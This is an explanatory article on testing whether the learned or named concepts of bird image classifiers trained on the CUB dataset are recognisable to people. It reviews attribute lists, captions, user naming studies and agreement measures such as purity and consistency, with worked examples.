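# Testing whether a bird classifier's concepts are recognisable to people, using human descriptions of parts, colours and actions

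## The question, and the words people have used for birds

An image classifier for birds takes a photograph and returns the name of a species. In most classifiers, a neural network turns the pixels into a score for each species, and people cannot interpret the numbers it computes along the way. Some classifiers first compute a set of *concepts*, numbers that should each stand for one visible feature, such as a yellow breast or a hooked bill, and then derive the species from them. A birdwatcher could then check the reasons as well as the answer, if the concepts are features people can recognise. One way to test this is to compare the concepts with the words people use to describe birds' body parts, colours and actions. There seems to be no standard test. Researchers have compared different models with different vocabularies, mostly on one collection of photographs, the Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011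 dataset (CUB).

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "yellow-headed blackbird" and gives a high value for concept 7 as the reason. To understand that reason, a person needs to know what concept 7 is. Some classifiers come with a list of concept names. In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023), which numbers the concepts from 0 to 111, concept 7 is "has_wing_color::black". Black wings are a fair reason to call a bird a blackbird, though they do little to distinguish one blackbird from another. In classifiers without a list, concept 7 is only a position in a row of numbers, and someone has to look at the photographs that give it a high value and try to find a word for them.

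### Named concepts and learned concepts

The usual classifier with a list of concepts is the concept bottleneck model. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) presents the version that most later bird studies start from, and cites similar models from 2009 for faces and animals. The model has two parts. The first, $g$, predicts $k$ concept values from the image $x$, giving $\hat c = g(x)$. The second, $f$, predicts the species from those values alone, so the whole model is $\hat y = f(g(x))$. Training needs photographs labelled with the species and a yes or no for every concept.

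Koh and colleagues trained $f$ and $g$ in three ways. In the independent version, $f$ learns from people's concept labels and receives the output of $g$ only at test time. In the sequential version, $g$ learns first and $f$ then learns from its predictions. The joint version trains both together, minimising the species error plus $\lambda$ times the concept error. For birds they set $\lambda$ to 0.01, which leaves the joint model some room to shift its concepts towards whatever helps predict the species.

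With 112 concepts, the joint model misclassified 19.9% of the test photographs, the independent model 24.0% and the sequential model 24.3%. An ordinary network with no concept labels misclassified 17.5%. The individual concept predictions were wrong only about 3% of the time. This error rate makes the models look somewhat better than they are, because only about one concept label in ten is a yes, and a program that always answered "no" would be wrong about 10% of the time. But the F1 score, which gives no credit for correct noes, was also high, at 0.92.

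A person who sees that such a model has the wing colour wrong can overwrite the value and let $f$ recompute the species. Koh and colleagues found that such corrections substantially raised accuracy on birds, but only after several were made. Their experiment took the corrections from the dataset's labels instead of from people, so every correction was right by the dataset's own standard. Real users would also have to understand what each concept means.

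A learned concept has no label. Koh and colleagues contrast their design with the self-explaining neural network of Melis and Jaakkola (2018), which forms its own concepts during training, without a supplied list of features. The training encourages these concepts to be diverse and smooth. In a concept bottleneck model, each concept is named in advance, and the check is whether the model's number for it still matches that name, whereas a learned concept can be named only after the model has learned it, and no name may fit. Both checks need a set of human words, and researchers have mostly used sets that other people had collected for other purposes.

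### CUB's attributes

In *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011) present a benchmark for telling similar categories apart. They gathered 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species from Flickr and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to filter and annotate them. To describe the birds, they used 312 yes-or-no attributes in 28 groups, all visual and drawn from whatbird.com, a website that helps people identify birds.

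The full list of attribute names, which jayelm (2019) posted on GitHub, is mostly about colour. Sixteen of the 28 groups describe colour: one each for the bill, crown, forehead, eye, nape, throat, breast, belly, back, wings, legs, upper side of the tail, under side of the tail, upperparts, underparts and the bird's primary colour. Nearly all of them have the same fifteen options, from black and white to buff, olive, rufous (reddish-brown) and iridescent, and together they contain 239 attributes. Another 31 attributes are patterns, such as a striped breast or an "eyebrow" on the head, 34 are shapes of the bill, tail, wings or whole body, and the remaining eight are sizes of the bird or lengths of its bill.

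The list follows the conventions of field guides, which do not always match ordinary speech. It has no group for head colour, so describing the yellow head of a yellow-headed blackbird takes four attributes (yellow crown, yellow forehead, yellow nape and yellow throat) where most people would use two words.

The attribute list contains no actions, although the photographs show them. Wah and colleagues mention birds flying, swimming and perching half-hidden behind branches, and say this variety of pose is one of the things that make the task hard. "Perching-like" and "tree-clinging-like" are body shapes, grouped with "duck-like", "owl-like" and "hummingbird-like", even though they sound like actions. "Perching-like" means the silhouette of a typical songbird, so it applies to a sparrow in mid-air as much as to one on a twig.

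Besides the attributes, each photograph is labelled with the positions of 15 body parts: the back, beak, belly, breast, crown, forehead, nape, tail and throat, and both eyes, legs and wings. Five workers clicked on each part, and Wah and colleagues took the median position and recorded whether the part was visible. These positions matter for any test of whether a "wing" concept depends on the wing.

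Each attribute label came from a single worker who was not a birding expert, as Koh and colleagues note. According to the dataset's readme file (copied in shiyegao's *cub200*), a label records the image, the attribute, whether the worker thought it was present, how certain the worker was, and how many seconds the answer took. Certainty runs from 1 to 4, where 2 is "guessing", 3 is "probably" and 4 is "definitely". The dataset also gives, for each species, the percentage of the time that people thought an attribute was present.

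### Captions and comparisons

A fixed list limits people to the words already on it. In *Learning Deep Representations of Fine-Grained Visual Descriptions*, Reed, Akata and colleagues (2016) instead collected ten sentences for every CUB photograph, each from a worker who had not been told the species. Workers had to write at least ten words, avoid figures of speech and leave out the species' name even if they knew it. They were also told not to describe the background or "any actions being taken".

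So the attributes exclude actions by design, and the caption writers were instructed to leave them out. A few captions may still include something close to an action. One example that Reed and colleagues print mentions a brown tail that "sticks up", which describes posture rather than plumage.

The writers could describe parts and colours in any words they liked, but their instructions included three example sentences and a labelled diagram of a bird's parts, down to the tarsus (the lower leg). These clearly affected the wording. One caption for the black-footed albatross includes "big wings", while others include "rectrices" (tail feathers) and "superciliaries" (the feathers above the eye). Such technical words are not evidence of what an untrained person sees in a bird.

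Reed and colleagues also tested how well the sentences distinguish species. They trained a model to match photographs with descriptions, then tested it on 50 species it had never seen, so it had to rely on the descriptions to identify them. At best, it named the species correctly in 50.9% of photographs using CUB's attributes and 56.8% using captions. Captions outperformed attributes once there were about four per photograph. Attributes were slightly better for finding photographs of a given species, at 50.0% to 48.7%. A simpler text model that recorded which words occurred, but not their order, reached 44.1% on naming the species. Part of the reason is presumably that the meaning of a bird description depends heavily on which colour goes with which part, and this model could not distinguish "white belly, black head" from "black belly, white head".

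For *Neural Naturalist*, Forbes, Kaeser-Chen and colleagues (2019) collected descriptions of birds without giving participants a diagram. Their dataset, Birds-to-Words, contains 16,067 short paragraphs about 3,347 pairs of photographs. Each paragraph describes how "animal 1" differs from "animal 2". The photographs come from iNaturalist, a site where amateurs record wildlife, so the dataset has no descriptions of CUB images. It is useful as a sample of how people describe birds when they have nothing to copy from. Participants divided the bird into head, wings, legs and beak without being asked to. They also wrote of a "heart-shaped face" and a "squat body", which CUB's list could not express.

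The amount of detail depended on the pair. Forbes and colleagues paired each photograph with another, which ranged from a bird of the same species to one that shared only the class Aves. A writer might need only "red body" to distinguish an easy pair, but a "tiny stripe above its eye" for a hard one. The features people mention therefore depend on which birds they are comparing, which a list of attributes doesn't show. This matters for the test because a classifier that has to separate 200 species may rely on differences that nobody would mention when describing one bird alone.

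Here too, the instructions excluded background, scenery and pose. Forbes and colleagues gave their writers "Animal 2 is perched on a coconut" as an example of what to avoid.

Some descriptions of CUB's species include actions. *Visual-Semantic Decomposition and Partial Alignment for Document-based Zero-Shot Learning* (2024) uses a longer text for each species. The text on the brown creeper describes the bird climbing tree trunks in a spiral, propped on its stiff tail, and then flying weakly to the foot of the next tree. A still photograph can show a small brown bird upright against bark, but not the spiral climb or the weak flight, so a concept computed from one image could at most respond to the posture.

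Of the three kinds of word, those for actions hardly enter the comparison. If a model had learned a concept for "flying" or "on water", people would name it at once, but none of the three main vocabularies would contain the word. A model could realistically learn such concepts. Koh and colleagues cut the CUB birds out of their photographs, pasted each species onto its own type of background for training, and shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network then got 62.7% of the photographs wrong, so it had been relying heavily on the background. The joint concept model got 48.2% wrong, so it had relied on the background too, though less.

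### From 312 attributes to 112

Few researchers use all 312 attributes. Koh and colleagues found the single-worker labels too noisy to train on, partly because workers chose different words for similar traits, such as "red" or "rufous" for the same belly. They cleaned the labels in two steps, and most later work uses the cleaned version.

Let $p_{s,a}$ be the share of training photographs of species $s$ in which the worker marked attribute $a$ as present. The species receives the attribute if a majority said so:

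$$c_{s,a} = 1 \ \text{ if } \ p_{s,a} > \tfrac{1}{2}, \quad \text{otherwise } 0.$$

If more than half of the crow photographs are labelled as having black wings, every crow photograph gets that label. An attribute then stays in the set only if at least ten species have it ($\sum_s c_{s,a} \geq 10$), which leaves 112 attributes. Counting the attribute names before and after this step shows which kinds were removed.

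| Kind of attribute | Full list | After the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 239 | 82 |
| Pattern | 31 | 16 |
| Shape | 34 | 9 |
| Size or length | 8 | 5 |
| Total | 312 | 112 |

Each of the 28 groups keeps at least one attribute, so no body part disappears. Only seven of the fifteen colour words remain: black, white, grey, brown, buff, yellow and blue, with blue kept only for the forehead and crown. Red, orange, green, olive, rufous, pink, purple and iridescent are gone. Only two of the fourteen body shapes remain, "duck-like" and "perching-like". The filter removes features that are rare across species, which are often the ones a birdwatcher would mention first.

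The Baltimore oriole, whose male is bright orange and black, is an example of this gap. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* lists every concept value behind one model's correct identification of an oriole. Yellow underparts contributed most, at 6.9%, followed by striped wings and a multi-coloured tail. Black wings (concept 7) added 4.0%. The model also predicted a breast with a solid pattern but none of the six available breast colours. Perhaps most workers chose orange and the filter then deleted it, or they split between orange and yellow and neither won a majority. In either case, the model's concepts don't include the breast colour that people would name first.

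The majority vote also turns the workers' *instance-level* labels, one set for each photograph, into *class-level* labels, one set for each species. Koh and colleagues call this an approximation that mostly holds, and they list the exceptions: parts hidden from view, and species in which males and females, or old and young birds, look different. Once the labels are class-level, the species alone determines all 112 of them. A network could therefore recognise the species by any means, including the background, then in effect look up that species' labels, and score perfectly on concept accuracy without examining the parts those labels describe.

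Even so, the 112 names are still in use. *ReCBM* (2026), on a concept bottleneck model from August 2026, describes birds with "has_throat_color: buff" and "has_bill_shape: dagger".

### What a vocabulary can test

With a vocabulary, we can ask three separate questions about concept 7: whether it has a name, whether people agree on that name, and whether the name accurately describes the photograph.

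For this purpose, a concept has a name if some word in the vocabulary fits what the concept responds to. A match is informative, but a failed match is harder to interpret because people may have a word for the concept that isn't on the list. The smaller and tidier the vocabulary, the more likely this is, and the less we can learn about the concept from a failed match. For example, a learned concept that tracked orange plumage would match none of the 112 attributes, but it would match several of the 312 and many descriptions in the captions.

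A fixed list of words tends to hide disagreement between people, since everybody chooses from the same options. Indiana University has published the words that people gave, without such a list, for bird attributes discovered in photographs. For one attribute, seven of the nine names refer to some sort of wing, one to an eye and one to a back. Of the accompanying descriptions, five are some kind of blue, two are "spotted", one is "black" and one is "grey". Most of these people had evidently noticed the same region, and a bare majority the same colour. Studies that ask people to name a model's concepts have to decide how much overlap counts as agreement.

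Whether a description is true of a bird has to be checked one photograph at a time. Forbes and colleagues came close to measuring this directly. They gave people a written comparison of two birds, with the two photographs in random order, and asked which bird was "animal 1" in the text. A right answer scored 1, a wrong one −1 and "no way to tell" 0. Human-written paragraphs averaged 1.00 when the birds came from different families, 0.85 within a genus and 0.55 within a species, though there were only twenty pairs at each level. Ordinary words evidently pick out the right bird most of the time, even among close lookalikes, and a concept's name would have to do the same.

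Class-level labels cannot show whether a concept matches what is visible in a particular photograph. The female yellow-headed blackbird is brown, but if most of the training photographs show males, every photograph of the species is labelled "black wings". A model that reports a high value for the "black wings" concept on a photograph of a female is then marked correct.

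## Asking people to name a model's concepts, 2018 to 2023

Researchers can test whether people recognise a learned concept by showing them what it responds to in a set of photographs and asking them to name it. Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues (2018) did this with twelve CUB species in *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, and let people use any words they liked. In *Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) gave people a fixed list that included body parts, colours and actions. The two studies got different kinds of answer, partly because the models differed and partly because they asked in different ways.

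### Naming in people's own words

Hamidi-Haines and colleagues started from an ordinary network that computed 4,096 numbers for each photograph just before it scored the species. Nobody could name that many. For each of the twelve species they therefore attached a small extra network, which compressed the 4,096 numbers into five *X-features* and then reproduced the original network's score for that species as a weighted sum:

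$$\text{score} \approx \sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i x_i$$

The training favoured X-features that were independent of one another, with only a few active in any one photograph. It used no human words, so the X-features are learned concepts. With the extra networks in place, the classifier had the same accuracy as before on eleven of the species and was slightly more accurate on the green jay (96.5% against 94.7%).

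For each photograph, the researchers kept the smallest set of X-features that made up at least 90% of the positive part of the score. If four X-features contributed 6, 3, 0.7 and 0.3, for example, they would keep the first two. They then turned each X-feature they kept into an *activation map*, a heat map laid over the photograph to show which region had produced the value. Their counts add up to 1,502 maps from 691 photographs, about two per photograph. They used 44 to 60 photographs of each species, nearly all that CUB holds, so the set probably included some that the network had trained on.

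Five annotators saw all the maps for one species together, without being told which X-feature each map came from. They sorted the maps into groups, named the groups, and left out any maps they could not place. They did not need to know the species. The researchers asked them not to make groups for only one or two photographs. Some did so anyway, and the researchers removed those groups.

The study had three research questions: how much of the network's reasoning people could name, whether their groups corresponded to the X-features, and how much the annotators agreed with one another.

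For most species, the annotators left roughly 20% to 40% of the maps unnamed, and they mostly left out the same ones. Maps named by all five people were the most common, followed by maps named by nobody. Some of the unnamed maps highlighted the edge of the picture or a patch of background with no clear meaning, which may indicate a problem with the classifier. Others made sense to the annotator, but there were too few like them to form a group. The unnamed share therefore somewhat overstates how much of the network's reasoning was unrecognisable.

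Most photographs had at least one named map, but most annotators named every map in fewer than half of the photographs, so the names often don't give the full reasons for a decision. Hamidi-Haines and colleagues attribute this to one strong X-feature dominating most decisions, with the rest too weak to produce a recognisable map.

For the second question, they used a measure called purity. Let $n_{G,i}$ be the number of maps in group $G$ that came from X-feature $i$, and $N$ the number of named maps. Then

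$$\text{CX-purity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_G \max_i n_{G,i}, \qquad \text{XC-purity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \max_G n_{G,i}.$$

CX-purity is 1 if every group contains maps from only one X-feature. XC-purity is 1 if all the maps from an X-feature are in one group. Averaged over the annotators, CX-purity ranged from 0.59 for the common tern to 0.90 for the northern fulmar. XC-purity was generally lower, from 0.37 for the common tern to 0.77 for the red-winged blackbird. A single X-feature often covered several things that people put in separate groups, so one name for it would have been wrong much of the time.

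The higher figures may not be much better than chance. The northern fulmar had 73 maps from 60 photographs, so one X-feature could account for up to 60 of the maps, or 82%. If it did, random sorting would score about 0.82, not much below 0.90.

### How far the names agreed

The third question was about agreement between people, and Hamidi-Haines and colleagues measured it in stages for every pair of annotators. They first asked whether both had named the same maps. If $A_i$ and $A_j$ are the sets of maps that two annotators named, the Jaccard index is

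$$J = \frac{|A_i \cap A_j|}{|A_i \cup A_j|}.$$

It averaged 0.79.

Next they compared the groups, ignoring the names. An algorithm paired each group from one annotator with at most one from the other, to cover as many as possible of the maps that both people had named. On average, 78% of those maps fell into paired groups. This rose to 91% when one group could match several, for example when one person's "Wing" covered another's "Open Wing" and "body".

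They compared the words only after that. Within the one-to-one pairs, the two names meant the same thing for 57% of the maps, counting "beak" and "nose" as the same. For 98%, the names were at least compatible, meaning that one could be part of the other, as with "Wing" and "Wing and Eye". This standard is generous, since in that example the second person named a part of the bird that the first did not.

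Multiplying these averages gives a rough estimate of overall agreement. Of the maps that at least one person named, both people named about 79%. They put 78% of those into matching groups, and gave the same name to 57% of the maps in matching groups. Overall, they agreed on about 35% of the maps, or about 60% with the looser standard for names.

Agreement varied widely by species. Annotators gave names with the same meaning to 98% of the matched maps for the red-winged blackbird but only 30% for the green-tailed towhee. The red-winged blackbird's conspicuous red shoulder patch may have helped. For Brewer's blackbird, one pair of annotators agreed on every name and another pair agreed on none. Hamidi-Haines and colleagues concluded that people used words too inconsistently for the names to be trusted as they stand, although the part-and-whole relations between the names were more reliable.

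Almost all the names were body parts. For four of the species, the researchers printed one annotator's complete set: eye, head, nose, beak, crown, forehead, throat, neck, open and closed wing, feet, tail, and "end of the white body". Only the last mentions a colour, whereas about three-quarters of the attributes in CUB's own list describe colour. The task explains much of this difference, because heat maps mark places and the annotators saw one species at a time, so the colour of a given part hardly changed between photographs.

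With the names attached, the researchers could count the explanations for a whole set of decisions. In this annotator's terms, the explanation was "eye" and "close wing" for 57% of the Laysan albatross photographs, and "eye" alone for 88% of the black-capped vireo photographs. The eye might be enough to identify this vireo, which has a red eye inside white "spectacles" on a dark head. But the word "eye" doesn't show whether the network responded to the red, the white or the contrast between them.

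Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues (2019) presented a shorter workshop version of the study that left out the purity question. *User-guided global explanations for deep image recognition* (Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues, 2021) reports another user study based on these counts of how often each reason occurs.

### How BotCL learns its concepts

Each X-feature belonged to a single species, so the mallard's five were unrelated to the black tern's five. Wang and colleagues' Bottleneck Concept Learner (BotCL) uses one set of concepts for all species. It is a concept bottleneck model trained without concept labels.

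BotCL finds its concepts with a mechanism called slot attention. An ordinary image network first turns the photograph into a grid, with a list of numbers describing each cell. Each concept $\kappa$ has a prototype $c_\kappa$, a list of numbers that the model adjusts during training, and BotCL compares the prototype with every cell of the grid. For birds, the result is

$$a_\kappa = \sigma\big(Q(c_\kappa)^\top K(F')\big).$$

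Here $F'$ is the grid with position information added, and $Q$ and $K$ are small networks that convert the prototype and the cells so that they can be compared. The function $\sigma$ maps each result to a value between 0 and 1. The values $a_\kappa$ form an attention map that is high wherever the photograph resembles the prototype.

BotCL then reduces each map to one number, $t_\kappa = \tanh(\sum_m a_{\kappa m})$, where $m$ runs over the cells. This number is near 0 if no cell matches, 0.76 if one cell matches fully, and 0.96 if two do. Finally, the model scores each species as a weighted sum of the concept values, $\hat y = Wt$, so anyone can see how much each concept contributed.

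BotCL has no concept labels, so it learns its concepts mostly from the species names. Besides the usual penalty for predicting the wrong species, it has a *contrastive loss*, which rewards similar concept values for two photographs of the same species and dissimilar values for photographs of different species. This pushes the model towards concepts that separate species, whether or not people have words for them.

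Two further terms, or regularisers, are meant to make the concepts easier to interpret. Let $v_\kappa$ be the image features of the region where concept $\kappa$ appears, weighted by the attention map. The consistency term is

$$l_{\text{con}} = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{\kappa}\ \underset{v_\kappa,\,v'_\kappa}{\text{mean}}\ \text{sim}(v_\kappa, v'_\kappa),$$

where $k$ is the number of concepts, sim is the cosine similarity, and $v_\kappa$ and $v'_\kappa$ come from two photographs that both show the concept strongly. Training makes this term as small as possible, so the regions for one concept come to resemble each other. The distinctiveness term does the reverse for different concepts. It takes the combined features $\bar v_\kappa$ of each concept and penalises similarity between them:

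$$l_{\text{dis}} = \frac{1}{k(k-1)}\sum_{\kappa \neq \kappa'} \text{sim}(\bar v_\kappa, \bar v_{\kappa'}).$$

A last term pushes every concept value towards 0 or 1, so that a concept is either present or absent.

These formulas compare the network's own features, and nothing in them prevents two regions from scoring as similar while looking unrelated to a person. When Wang and colleagues varied the weight of the two regularisers, accuracy on birds hardly changed. They did not repeat the user study without the regularisers, so it is unclear how much these help people to recognise the bird concepts.

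BotCL was accurate enough to make it worth testing whether people could recognise its concepts. It named the right species in 74.0% of CUB photographs, against 73.1% for an ordinary network of the same type.

### A list of thirty words

For the user study, Wang and colleagues trained BotCL with 20 concepts on 50 of the CUB species. For each concept, they recruited 30 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, showed them photographs with the concept's attention map, and asked them to choose the words that best described the highlighted regions.

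The researchers considered asking for descriptions in people's own words, but decided against it because such descriptions are hard to compare. Instead, they wrote a list of 30 words, which they printed in the supplementary materials of *Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification*.

| Group | Words |
|---|---|
| Body part (9) | head, beak, neck, breast, back, wing, tail, leg, crawl |
| Colour (10) | black, white, grey, brown, beige, red, yellow, green, blue, colorful |
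| Texture (2) | spotted, striped |
| Action (4) | perching, climbing, flying, swimming |
| Background (5) | sky, sea, land, grass, tree |

"Crawl" is presumably a slip for "claw". The list covers parts, colours, actions, textures and backgrounds. It includes the actions that CUB's attributes and captions leave out, and it lets people report that a concept responds to the water rather than the bird. But its entries are single words, unlike CUB's attributes, so people could choose "yellow" from one group and "breast" from another, but not "yellow breast" as one answer.

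Participants could also answer "None of them" if they found nothing consistent in the photographs. Otherwise, according to the supplementary materials, they had to choose one word from each group. But the scoring accounts for some groups getting more answers than others, so people could evidently leave a group out.

### The three measures and BotCL's scores

The simplest of the three measures is the *concept discovery rate*, the share of people who found something to name:

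$$\text{CDR} = \frac{\text{answers other than "None of them"}}{\text{all answers}}$$

It doesn't matter which words they chose. If 30 people choose 30 different combinations of words, the rate is 1.

*Concept consistency* measures whether people chose the same words. With $R_{gi}$ for the word that person $i$ chose from group $g$, and $P$ for the set of all pairs of people, it is

$$\text{CC} = \sum_{g} w_g\, r_g\, \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(i,j)\in P} \mathbb{1}[R_{gi} = R_{gj}].$$

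The last part is the share of pairs whose words match. The weight $w_g$ is larger for groups that people used more often, and $r_g$ is a discount for "None of them".

The printed formula for the discount, $r_g = 1 - \eta'_g/\eta$, cannot be right. Here $\eta$ is the number of pairs and $\eta'_g$ is the number in which both people chose a word. If everybody chooses a word, $r_g$ is 0 and so is the consistency, however well people agree. But in a parallel study with handwritten digits, Wang and colleagues report a consistency of 0.838 for a set of concepts that everybody could name. They presumably computed something else, perhaps $\eta'_g/\eta$ itself. The scores are therefore safer for comparing sets of concepts within the study than for estimating how often two people agreed.

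The third measure, *mutual information between concepts*, checks whether people described different concepts differently. Let $H$ be the counts of all the words chosen for one concept, and $H'$ the counts for another. Then

$$\text{MIC} = \text{MI}(H, H').$$

The value, averaged over all pairs of concepts, rises when two concepts attract similar answers, so lower is better.

For comparison, the researchers put two other sets of 20 bird concepts through the same test. For each concept in the first set, they chose a word or combination of words from the list, found ten photographs that showed it, and marked the region by hand. For the second set, they highlighted random regions in randomly chosen photographs.

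| Concepts (CUB) | Discovery rate | Consistency | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made by hand | 0.949 | 0.595 | 0.512 |
| BotCL | 0.874 | 0.530 | 0.549 |
| Random | 0.212 | 0.198 | 0.574 |

The discovery rate is strong evidence that people saw something in BotCL's concepts. It was 90% of the way from the random concepts' score to the handmade ones', and consistency was 84% of the way. About one person in five gave a word even for random highlights, so a few of BotCL's successes may also have come from people finding a pattern because they had been asked for one.

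People often chose different words for the handmade concepts, which had a consistency of 0.595, even though the researchers had built these concepts around words on the list. The examples they printed are a tail, a breast, a back, a wing, a neck and a head. Someone who sees ten highlighted tails on birds of different colours can easily choose "tail" but has no good answer for the colour. Some of the disagreement about BotCL's concepts probably has the same cause.

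The evidence that people could tell the concepts apart is weaker. BotCL's mutual information score is only 40% of the way from the random score to the handmade one, and those two scores differ by just 0.062, with standard deviations of around 0.03. Wang and colleagues describe the concepts as mutually distinct. That seems fair for the digits, where BotCL scored 0.199 against 0.438 for random highlights. But people described many of the twenty bird concepts with the same few words, mainly "wing", "leg", "black" and "perching", so those concepts cannot be very distinct.

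The study also compared BotCL's concepts with random highlights, which are easy to reject, but not with concepts from an ordinary network or another concept-learning method. It therefore shows that people can name most of BotCL's concepts, but not that they can do so because of BotCL's design.

How a concept is displayed also affects whether people can identify it. In the digit study, most participants could not identify one of the concepts because its highlights were too faint to notice. Stronger colours might have raised its discovery rate.

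### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented answers, five people look at the photographs for one concept. Each person can choose one of six phrases ("yellow head", "yellow breast", "black wing", "striped tail", "perching" or "flying") or "none of these".

| Person | Invented answer |
|---|---|
| A | yellow breast |
| B | yellow breast |
| C | yellow breast |
| D | yellow head |
| E | none of these |

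Four of the five chose a phrase, so the discovery rate is $4/5 = 0.80$.

The four people who chose a phrase form six pairs. Three of these match (A with B, A with C, and B with C), so the agreement is $3/6 = 0.50$. If person E, who answered "none of these", counts as disagreeing with everybody, there are ten pairs and the agreement is $3/10 = 0.30$. The two scores differ only in how they treat "none of these", so a consistency score means little unless we know how the researchers handled that answer.

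Some agreement would occur by luck. If people picked blindly among six phrases, two of them would match one time in six. To correct for this, subtract the chance agreement $p_e$ from the observed agreement $p_o$, and divide by the largest improvement on chance that was possible:

$$\frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.50 - 0.167}{1 - 0.167} = 0.40$$

A score of 0 means no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

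The one-in-six figure assumes that people are equally likely to choose each phrase, which is rarely true. Suppose that, over many concepts, 70% of people's answers about actions are "perching", with 10% each for "flying", "swimming" and "climbing". Two people who answer in these proportions without looking will agree with probability $0.7^2 + 3 \times 0.1^2 = 0.52$, so an observed agreement of 0.50 would be slightly worse than chance.

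Fleiss's kappa, a common measure of agreement among several people, deals with this by estimating chance from how often people actually used each answer. It needs many concepts, because for a single concept it always equals $-1/(n-1)$ for $n$ people, whatever they answered. *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* (2022), in which people labelled concepts learned by a language model, reports Fleiss's kappa and a similar measure, Krippendorff's alpha, alongside plain agreement. Wang and colleagues report no such correction for the birds, although their random concepts give some idea of how people answer when there is no real concept to recognise.

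### What a fixed list does to the answers

The free naming of 2018 gives an idea of how much disagreement a fixed list can hide. Two people's names for matched groups had the same meaning for 57% of the maps and were compatible for 98%. For the 41% where the names were compatible but differed in meaning, one person had typically been more specific or had included an extra part. Giving both people a list with "wing" but without "open wing" would have removed much of this disagreement without changing what they saw.

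That 57% is not comparable with BotCL's consistency of 0.530, so the two figures don't show that the list made things worse. The 57% leaves out every map that either person had declined to name or had grouped differently. BotCL's score averages over separate groups of words and is reduced for people who found nothing.

Features missing from the list are harder to detect. Wang and colleagues' nine body parts do not include the eye, crown, forehead or throat. The annotator whose concept names Hamidi-Haines and colleagues printed used all four, and "eye" alone accounted for most of the black-capped vireo's explanations. With the list of 30 words, that person would probably have chosen "head" for the eye, and so would someone who thought the concept was the crown, so the two would have counted as agreeing. Someone stricter might have chosen "None of them" if no word fit, and a recognisable concept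 would then have counted as unrecognisable in the discovery rate.

Splitting the words into groups can also hide disagreement. Suppose the people in the invented example had chosen a colour and a body part separately. All four who found something would have chosen "yellow", so agreement on colour would be 1. Agreement on the part would be 0.50, because one would have chosen "head" and the other three "breast". The average would be 0.75, although only half of the pairs of people agreed on which yellow part they were looking at. If two had chosen "head" and two "breast", agreement on colour would still be 1, but nobody could tell from the answers what the concept was.

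Wang and colleagues avoided this with the digits by combining position and shape into 24 answers, such as a circle in the lower part, because they regarded the position as a modifier of the shape. "Yellow" modifies "breast" in much the same way, but they scored the bird groups separately. Combining parts and colours would have made 90 answers and presumably lowered the score, but the score would have been closer to what a birdwatcher needs to know.

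Free naming has drawbacks too. Someone has to decide that "beak" and "nose" are the same, and what to do with names such as "multiple parts captured" or "bottom body", which Hamidi-Haines and colleagues could not match with anything. With five annotators, one person's habits also have a lot of influence. Letting people give several names can reduce the problem of different wording. For *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024), which is not about birds, twelve people gave up to five labels to each dimension of a network, and the researchers displayed the most frequent labels.

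Researchers can also test whether a concept is recognisable without settling on a vocabulary. In *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models*, De Santis, Bich and colleagues (2025) gave 72 people 18 questions each. For some questions, participants had to pick out the one image that did not represent the same concept as the rest. A person can do this by seeing what the other images have in common, even without a word for it. Other questions required a name, so the design can separate concepts that people cannot see from those they can see but not name.

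Other recent studies instead ask people only to judge a name that already exists. Participants in *Discover-then-Name* (2024) rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how consistent a concept's images were and how accurate its name was. *CFM* (2026) includes similar ratings from Mechanical Turk workers. Rating names is quick and allows any vocabulary, but accepting a name is easier than finding one. Person D in the example, who chose "yellow head", might well have given "yellow breast" a 4 if it had been printed above the photographs.

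### Why an action can be easy to name and say little about the species

"Perching" was by far the safest choice on Wang and colleagues' list, because most bird photographs show a bird sitting on something and the word is therefore true of almost any ten of them. Someone looking at ten highlighted wings on perched birds can correctly choose "wing", "black" and "perching". But "perching" describes the photographs, and nothing suggests that the concept would change if the birds were flying. When a fixed list includes a group for actions, some of the agreement will come from words that fit the photographs but not necessarily the concept.

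Suppose, however, that a model really has learned a concept for perching. People would recognise it at once. Its value for identifying a bird depends on how much more often one species perches in photographs than another, which Bayes' rule makes precise:

$$\frac{P(A \mid \text{feature})}{P(B \mid \text{feature})} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(\text{feature} \mid A)}{P(\text{feature} \mid B)}$$

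The last fraction is the factor by which seeing the feature should multiply the odds of species $A$ over species $B$. In an invented example, 80% of the photographs of one songbird and 75% of those of another show the bird perching, so the fraction is 1.07 and the odds hardly change. A yellow head appears in 90% of the photographs of the first species and 2% of those of the second, so the fraction is 45. People can easily see and name both features, but only the yellow head helps them tell these two species apart.

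Some actions narrow down the species better. "Swimming" practically rules out a sparrow, but it doesn't help tell one duck from another, and much of the difficulty of CUB lies in distinguishing such close relatives. *Towards Compositionality in Concept Learning* (2024) lists the label "Birds with food in their beaks" next to two CUB concepts, one for wrens and one for seagulls. The action is easy to name, but it doesn't distinguish even these two very different birds.

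Some body parts and backgrounds are also less useful for telling species apart. One of BotCL's concepts covers the birds' feet, which look similar in most species. Wang and colleagues tested its importance by searching for the photographs whose concept values were most similar to those of a yellow-headed blackbird. The eight closest photographs stayed the same when they switched off the feet concept, but included more black-headed birds when they switched off the concept for the yellow head. De Santis and colleagues found a concept for tree trunks in their model's explanation of a dark-eyed junco, and note that it matters less for identifying the species than the concepts for the eyes, beak and wings.

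None of the three measures in the BotCL study accounts for how much each concept contributes to the classifier's decisions. A feet concept that everybody can name raises the average discovery rate as much as a yellow head does, because all 20 concepts count equally. BotCL's weights $W$ show how much each concept adds to each species' score, so the study could have used them to weight the discovery rate and report how much of a typical decision depends on concepts people can name. Hamidi-Haines and colleagues came closer to this in 2018, because their annotators saw only maps of X-features that together made up at least 90% of the positive evidence for a species.

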